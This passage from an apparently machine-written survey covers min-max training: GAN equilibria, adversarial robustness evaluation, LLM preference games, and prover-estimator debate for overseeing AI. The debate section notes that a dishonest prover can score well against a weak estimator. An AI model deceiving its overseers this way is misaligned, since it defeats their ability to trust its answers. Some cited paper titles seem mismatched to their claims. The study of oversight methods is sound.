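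Gradient ascent with a fixed number of steps is smooth in this sense, but the constants can be large. If f is not concave in y, each ascent step of size 0.1/L can magnify the effect of a change in x by a factor of 1.1. Over 40 steps this compounds to a factor of about 45. The bound for stochastic gradient descent contains the fourth power of this factor, which is about four million.

The resulting x is safe only against the listed algorithms. For 3x² + 5xy + y², an opponent that takes one ascent step of size 0.1 from y = 0 reaches y = 0.5x, which gives f = 5.75x². The minimiser therefore ends at x = 0, where this opponent stays at y = 0, even though φ(0) is infinite.

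Mangoubi and Vishnoi let the maximiser move from its current y only along greedy paths, on which f keeps rising fast enough or curves upwards strongly enough. The maximiser takes the highest value of f it can reach this way. In a greedy adversarial equilibrium, y is an approximate local maximum of f(x, ·), and x is an approximate local minimum of this highest reachable value, smoothed to remove its jumps.

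Such a pair exists for every bounded, unconstrained function whose Hessian is Lipschitz. Mangoubi and Vishnoi's algorithm finds one from any starting point, using a number of evaluations polynomial in d, 1/ε and the other constants. Because greedy paths can be long, the equilibrium covers more replies than a purely local notion does, but these paths cannot cross a deep valley. In the earlier example x² + xy + y² − y, with y between −1 and 1, an opponent at y = 1 would have to let f fall before reaching the better reply at y = −1.

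### Accepting a distribution over pairs

Another option is to accept a whole run as the answer. Suppose both players use projected GDA for T steps on closed, bounded, convex sets of diameter D, with step size D/(G√T), and save every pair visited. For any fixed target u in X, the standard analysis of online gradient descent gives

average over t of f_x(xₜ, yₜ)·(xₜ − u) ≤ DG/√T.

The proof treats each gradient as a given linear function, so it needs no convexity. Now draw one of the saved pairs at random. If f is L-smooth, the minimiser can gain at most

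δG/√T + Lδ²/2

on average by always moving towards u, by a fixed fraction of the way that never exceeds a distance δ. The same bound holds for the maximiser. With G = L = 1, δ = 0.05 and T = 10,000, neither gains more than 0.00175.

This is a local form of coarse correlated equilibrium, in which one joint draw determines both players' choices. It lets a cycling run count as an answer and takes little computation to reach, but it guarantees little about φ. On the unit-square problem, a list containing only (0, 0) qualifies, even though φ(0) = 1, the worst possible value.

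Allowing moves of any length would make the notion much stronger. In a min-max problem, each player's part of the distribution would then be an optimal mixed strategy, so finding such a distribution would be as hard as solving the global problem with mixed strategies.

### Choosing a method

A user can work down the table and take the first row whose condition holds. The step counts omit constants and logarithms, and ε measures the quantity that the row's guarantee keeps small. A guarantee is "global" if it compares the result with every allowed choice, and "local" otherwise.

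| What is known about f | Method | Steps | What it finds | Local or global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth and convex-concave | Extragradient | 1/ε | Saddle point | Global |
| PŁ in both variables, and a saddle point exists | Alternating GDA with γ of order κ² | log(1/ε) | Saddle point | Global |
| Strongly convex-concave in the outputs of extremely wide two-layer networks | Alternating GDA from random weights | log(1/ε), with high probability | Saddle point | Global |
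| Concave in y | Fast descent on φ | 1/ε³ | Stationary point of φ, with a near-best reply | Local in x, global in y |
| PŁ in y | Smoothed-AGDA | κ/ε² | Stationary point of φ, with a near-best reply | Local in x, global in y |
| Near-best replies are easy to find for another reason | Gradient descent with a max-oracle | 1/ε⁴ oracle calls | Stationary point of φ, with a near-best reply | Local in x, global in y |
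| Weak Minty condition with r < 1/(2L) | Extragradient with short actual steps | 1/ε² | First-order stationary point, possibly false | Local |
| The opponent uses known smooth algorithms | Descent through those algorithms | 1/ε⁴ or fewer | x that is stationary against those algorithms | Local, and only for those opponents |
| Bounded and unconstrained, with a Lipschitz Hessian | Mangoubi and Vishnoi's algorithm | Polynomial in d and 1/ε | Greedy adversarial equilibrium | Local in x, greedy paths in y |
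| Unconstrained, with f_yy invertible wherever f_y = 0 and low values of P confined to a bounded region | Dong and colleagues' penalty method | 1/ε² | First-order stationary point, possibly false | Local |
| Smooth on a box, with no degeneracies | STON'R from a corner | Finite, with no polynomial bound | First-order stationary point, possibly false | Local |
| Only smooth, on closed, bounded, convex sets | Projected GDA, saving every pair | 1/ε² | Distribution from which small moves towards a fixed target gain little | Local, on average |

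## Judging a trained neural network by these standards

Few trained networks provably meet the conditions in the table above, so judging one means measuring its final weights and testing it against new opponents. Researchers have done this in some detail for GANs and for classifiers under attack, but the evidence for language models is newer and more limited.

### Where GAN training ends

In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) trained two kinds of GAN on three datasets: numbers drawn from two bell curves, MNIST digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. At the end of training they measured the gradient and computed the largest eigenvalues, by magnitude, of the joint Jacobian used in the stability test and of each player's own Hessian.

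The gradients were small, and most runs had reached a stable stationary point. Many of the Jacobian's eigenvalues had large imaginary parts, so the rotation seen in two-variable examples also occurs in real networks. The generator's Hessian always had directions of downward curvature, so none of these points was a local saddle point, but the samples were still good.

Berard and colleagues compare the generator to a ball on a saddle-shaped surface that turns as the discriminator responds to the generator. The ball rolls off if the surface is still, but stays at the centre if the surface turns fast enough.

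Whether the points were local minimax points depends on the matrix S from the second-order test, which the study did not compute. The exception is CIFAR-10 with the "non-saturating" GAN loss, where the discriminator's own Hessian shows that it could still improve by a small move, so the pair was not a local minimax point either. This loss gives the generator its own objective, so the game is only approximately a min-max problem. The step sizes in the MNIST runs with this loss also did not favour local minimax points, because the discriminator's learning rate was a quarter of the generator's, whereas the local theory calls for a faster maximiser.

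The largest eigenvalues of the Hessian can rule out a local saddle point but cannot confirm one. *Combating Mode Collapse in GAN training* (2020) therefore used the full Hessian spectrum to study GAN training.

### GANs without a saddle point

A GAN may have no saddle point. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, proved this for several standard GAN losses when the generator cannot produce samples as spread out as the data.

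Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The generator produces wz + u, where z is standard normal and w must lie between −1 and 1. The discriminator D can be any function whose slope is at most 1 in absolute value. The payoff is the average of D over the data minus its average over the generated samples, as in a Wasserstein GAN.

The best generator has w = 1 and u = 0, so its samples have the right centre but too little spread. The best discriminator against it is D(s) = |s|, which gives a payoff of 0.80. If D stays fixed, the generator can lower the payoff to 0.43 by shifting its samples by u = 1, because they are then further from 0 on average. But a discriminator chosen after the shift can raise the payoff to 1.17. The original pair is therefore a global minimax point but not a saddle point. The game has no saddle point, because the generator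 in a saddle point must minimise φ, and |s| is the only best reply to that generator, up to an added constant.

If the generator can reproduce the data exactly, there is a saddle point where the discriminator gives every sample the same score. Farnia and Ozdaglar argue that this case matters little in practice, because such a generator merely copies the training set and the regularisation in modern GANs prevents this copying.

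They also trained three common types of GAN on MNIST and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, for 200,000 generator steps. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. In all six experiments, the images lost all their quality and the generator's loss fell quickly from the start. The drop in loss means that none of the GANs had ended at a local saddle point.

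In a second test, the discriminator was allowed to respond. For each generator step, it took 50 steps to raise its payoff, with a penalty for moving away from its trained state. This time the payoff and the images changed little, as one would expect at a solution where the generator moves first. But the discriminator searched only near its trained state, so the test would have missed a better response further away.

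Training with such replies from the start also helped. On CIFAR-10, it raised the Inception score, which is higher when images are recognisable and varied, from 5.12 to 5.72 for one GAN and from 5.62 to 6.12 for a larger version. Part of the gain may come from more computation, because the discriminator took 20 steps for each generator step instead of the usual five.

### Robust accuracy and the strength of the attack

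For a classifier, the counterpart of φ is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Accuracy under any one attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) includes results for one CIFAR-10 network under increasingly strong attacks:

| Attack | Images still classified correctly |
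|---|---|
| One gradient step | 60.4% |
| 20 steps | 52.7% |
| 100 steps | 51.1% |
| AutoAttack | 48.1% |

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Two follow the gradient with automatically chosen step sizes, one looks for the nearest decision boundary, and one makes random changes without using gradients. The last kind helps to detect gradient masking, where a defence looks strong because it hides gradients from the attacker, but the network remains vulnerable (*Geometry Is Not Robustness*, 2026). Checking whether the attack has converged also helps. In *Auto-ART* (2026), a check based on first-order stationarity flagged 11 of 12 setups known to mask gradients.

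RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy when an attacker can shift each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 network classified 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% of attacked images correctly. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 44.04% under attack, and four other published defences scored below 2%.

Even AutoAttack can overstate robustness, because it isn't designed for the particular defence under test. One network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have ranked it first. An attack adapted to the network's unusual extra layer cut this to 73.10%. For another network, adding attacks copied from the model it was based on lowered the score from 71.28% to 64.20%.

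A certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper bound. One network on the leaderboard is provably robust on 32.24% of the test images and scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between these figures. But it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

All these figures apply to one set of allowed perturbations. *Auto-ART* tested ten networks with several ways of limiting the perturbation's size, and the worst result for each network was on average 23.5 percentage points worse than the result with only one.

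### Preference games between language models

Developers commonly train language models on human preferences by fitting a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. These scores cannot represent a cycle, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Preference games avoid this problem by comparing answers directly. Two policies answer the same prompt, and the payoff is the probability that a rater prefers the first answer.

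*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) compares two versions of this game. Suppose 40% of raters rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A.

If both policies choose at the same time, the equilibrium is to pick A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. In the Stackelberg version, a leader answers first and a follower sees the answer before replying. The leader should pick A because, whatever the follower replies, at least 40% of raters prefer A, compared with 35% for B and 25% for C. Randomising would not help the leader.

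The payoff is linear in each policy's probabilities, so both versions are convex-concave and have a global solution. This no longer holds when the variables are a network's weights. Pásztor and colleagues train the Stackelberg version with GDA, using larger steps for the follower. Of the step-size ratios they tried (1, 5 and 10), 5 worked best. A single network can play both roles, with an added instruction to improve the previous answer when it acts as the follower. The players then share weights, so the local theory, which assumes separate variables, does not directly apply.

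They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, for 1,000 steps. According to the preference model, the leader's answers beat the original model's 73% of the time and tied with those of a model trained for the simultaneous game. The follower's answers beat the original model's 80% of the time and the leader's own answers 60.5% of the time.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which approximates human comparisons of answers, rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the leader and 44.6% for the follower. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the leader improved from 67.5% to 71.7%, but the follower scored 61.9%.

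These results show that the training improves answers, but not that it reaches an equilibrium. Testing for an equilibrium would require freezing the leader and training new followers against it. The existing follower puts an upper bound of 39.5% on the leader's worst-case share of preferences, and a stronger follower might lower that bound. Pásztor and colleagues acknowledge that their method's convergence guarantee covers averages over the run, not the final policies.

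### What the debate guarantee assumes

Debate is a proposal for training AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a version with unequal roles:

1. The prover answers a question and breaks its argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
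3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a claim simple enough for a human to judge.

The prover gains if it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's errors, and the estimator loses the same amount. This scoring rule is meant to handle arguments whose flaw neither side can locate. If one of 100 subclaims is false but nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each a probability of 99%. The prover then has no large error to point to, so it gains little from the hidden flaw.

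The theorem guarantees that in every Stackelberg equilibrium where the prover moves first, up to a small tolerance, the prover's answer is correct with probability above 1 − 4ε. It assumes that some available prover can answer every subclaim correctly and that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities have little effect on the conclusion. Beth Barnes, who first described the problem of hidden flaws, considers stability a strong requirement because it excludes proofs in which every step must be right.

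The equilibrium must also be accurate enough that each player's payoff is within ε/(2n) of the best it could get from any available strategy, where n is the length of the question in bits. For ε = 0.01 and n = 1,000, that margin is 0.000005, with payoffs ranging from −1 to 1. Because the comparison covers every strategy, the target is a global minimax point, which guarantees the prover's payoff, unlike a local minimax point or a first-order stationary point.

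Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not prove that training reaches this equilibrium. They say that methods which converge to Stackelberg equilibria would work and recommend several estimator updates for each prover update. Their proof uses gradient descent to construct a good estimator, but they point out that nobody can run this procedure because each step needs the true answers. The proof shows only that a sufficiently small estimator exists. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarize the work in *Prover-Estimator Debate* and say the biggest empirical question is how to design a training setup that demonstrates the theory's predictions.

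They also suggest using the prover's average payoff to tell whether training has succeeded. This works only if the estimator is close to a best reply, because a dishonest prover can score well against a poor estimator, just as a vulnerable classifier can appear robust under a weak attack.

### The experiment in *When Debate Fails*

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models in prover-estimator debate on questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice test on passages often several thousand words long. The prover and estimator started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model, and had separate weights during training. Two larger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge, with a majority vote over repeated checks.

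Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per claim. The estimator trained after every iteration to minimise its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the judge's verdict. The prover trained by reinforcement learning every five iterations, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

Guan and Hou describe two baselines, a single model that answers directly and an older form of debate, but report results for neither. Their only comparison is with an untrained prover and estimator on 300 held-out questions. They report no final-answer accuracy, so the results do not show whether debate made the answers better or worse.

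The estimator's Brier score avoided some of the worst values of the untrained pair but showed no steady improvement, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's reward was mostly negative, and the prover's distance from the original model stayed almost flat, so it had hardly changed. Runs with models of three and eight billion parameters were similarly noisy. The largest run took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout.

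Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory do not translate into equilibria that gradient-based training can learn, and that the cause is structural and not just a matter of scale. The experiment does show a failure to learn. It does not show that training fails when the theorem's assumptions hold, because several of them did not:

- The arguments were not stable, since the subclaims drifted away from the original claim.
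- Nothing indicates that the prover could answer its own subclaims correctly.
- The judge's verdicts were noisy, and the rewards correlated only weakly with correctness.
- The estimator minimised its Brier score while the prover had a different reward, so the game was not the zero-sum game in the theorem.

The prover also made only about 20 updates in 100 iterations. That is too few to show whether the equilibrium attracts or repels training, and it does not fit the paper's claim that the agents converged to strategies that exploit the estimator.

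A better test would use claims that a program can check, and would train the estimator until its probabilities were accurate before the prover started to learn. Guan and Hou propose similar steps. If both players then learned but the prover still settled on wrong answers, that would be evidence that training finds something other than the equilibrium.

### Does worst-case hardness matter in practice?

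There is a good case that the hardness theorems rarely matter in practice. GANs learned to produce good images without any general guarantee. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% for networks published in 2018 to 74% for those published in 2024. Ordinary losses may be unlike the known hard functions. Designers can also change the problem to make training easier, for example by penalising large gradients in the discriminator.

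But a GAN can produce good images without having solved its min-max problem. Berard and colleagues obtained good samples at points that were not local saddle points, and in some cases at unstable points. Users may often not need the solution the theory describes, but that does not make it easy to find. Published runs are also a favourable sample, since Farnia and Ozdaglar describe GAN training as requiring an exhaustive search over settings and architectures.

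The simplest of Berard and colleagues' experiments suggests that training is often unstable because of rotation around the stationary point, rather than because the problem is hard. On the data from two bell curves, plain gradient descent did not settle, even though each network had only 100 hidden units and the gradients had no sampling noise. Extragradient did settle on the same problem. Rotation can explain this difference, but the exponential lower bound cannot, because it applies to both methods.

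Evidence that worst-case hardness matters would require a family of realistic training problems on which every known method needs exponentially more steps as the networks grow. None of these experiments tested for such a family. For now, the local theory of GDA explains unstable training better than the hardness theorems do. Those theorems explain why nobody can offer a guarantee for all smooth losses.

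### What to report about a trained system

A useful report on a system trained by min-max optimisation should state:

- each player's loss and allowed choices, who moves first, and whether the players share weights. If the losses do not sum to zero, results about min-max problems may not apply.
- which kind of solution the developers claim to have found, and by which definition.
- the optimiser, both learning rates, the number of steps each player takes per round, how many runs failed, and how the developers chose the final weights.
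- the length of each player's gradient at those weights, measured on a large sample, and how far each player moved from its starting point.
- for a claimed local minimax point, the extreme eigenvalues of f_yy and S, and how many eigenvalues the developers computed.
- the result against new opponents trained from scratch while the system stays frozen, including at least one designed for this particular system. The report should give the number of steps and restarts, and show how the result changes as they increase. If it is still getting worse at the largest budget, it is not yet a good estimate of the worst case.
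- any certificate, with the exact set of opponents it covers.
- performance on the real task, as measured by people or models that took no part in the training, with results for every baseline and for the untrained system.
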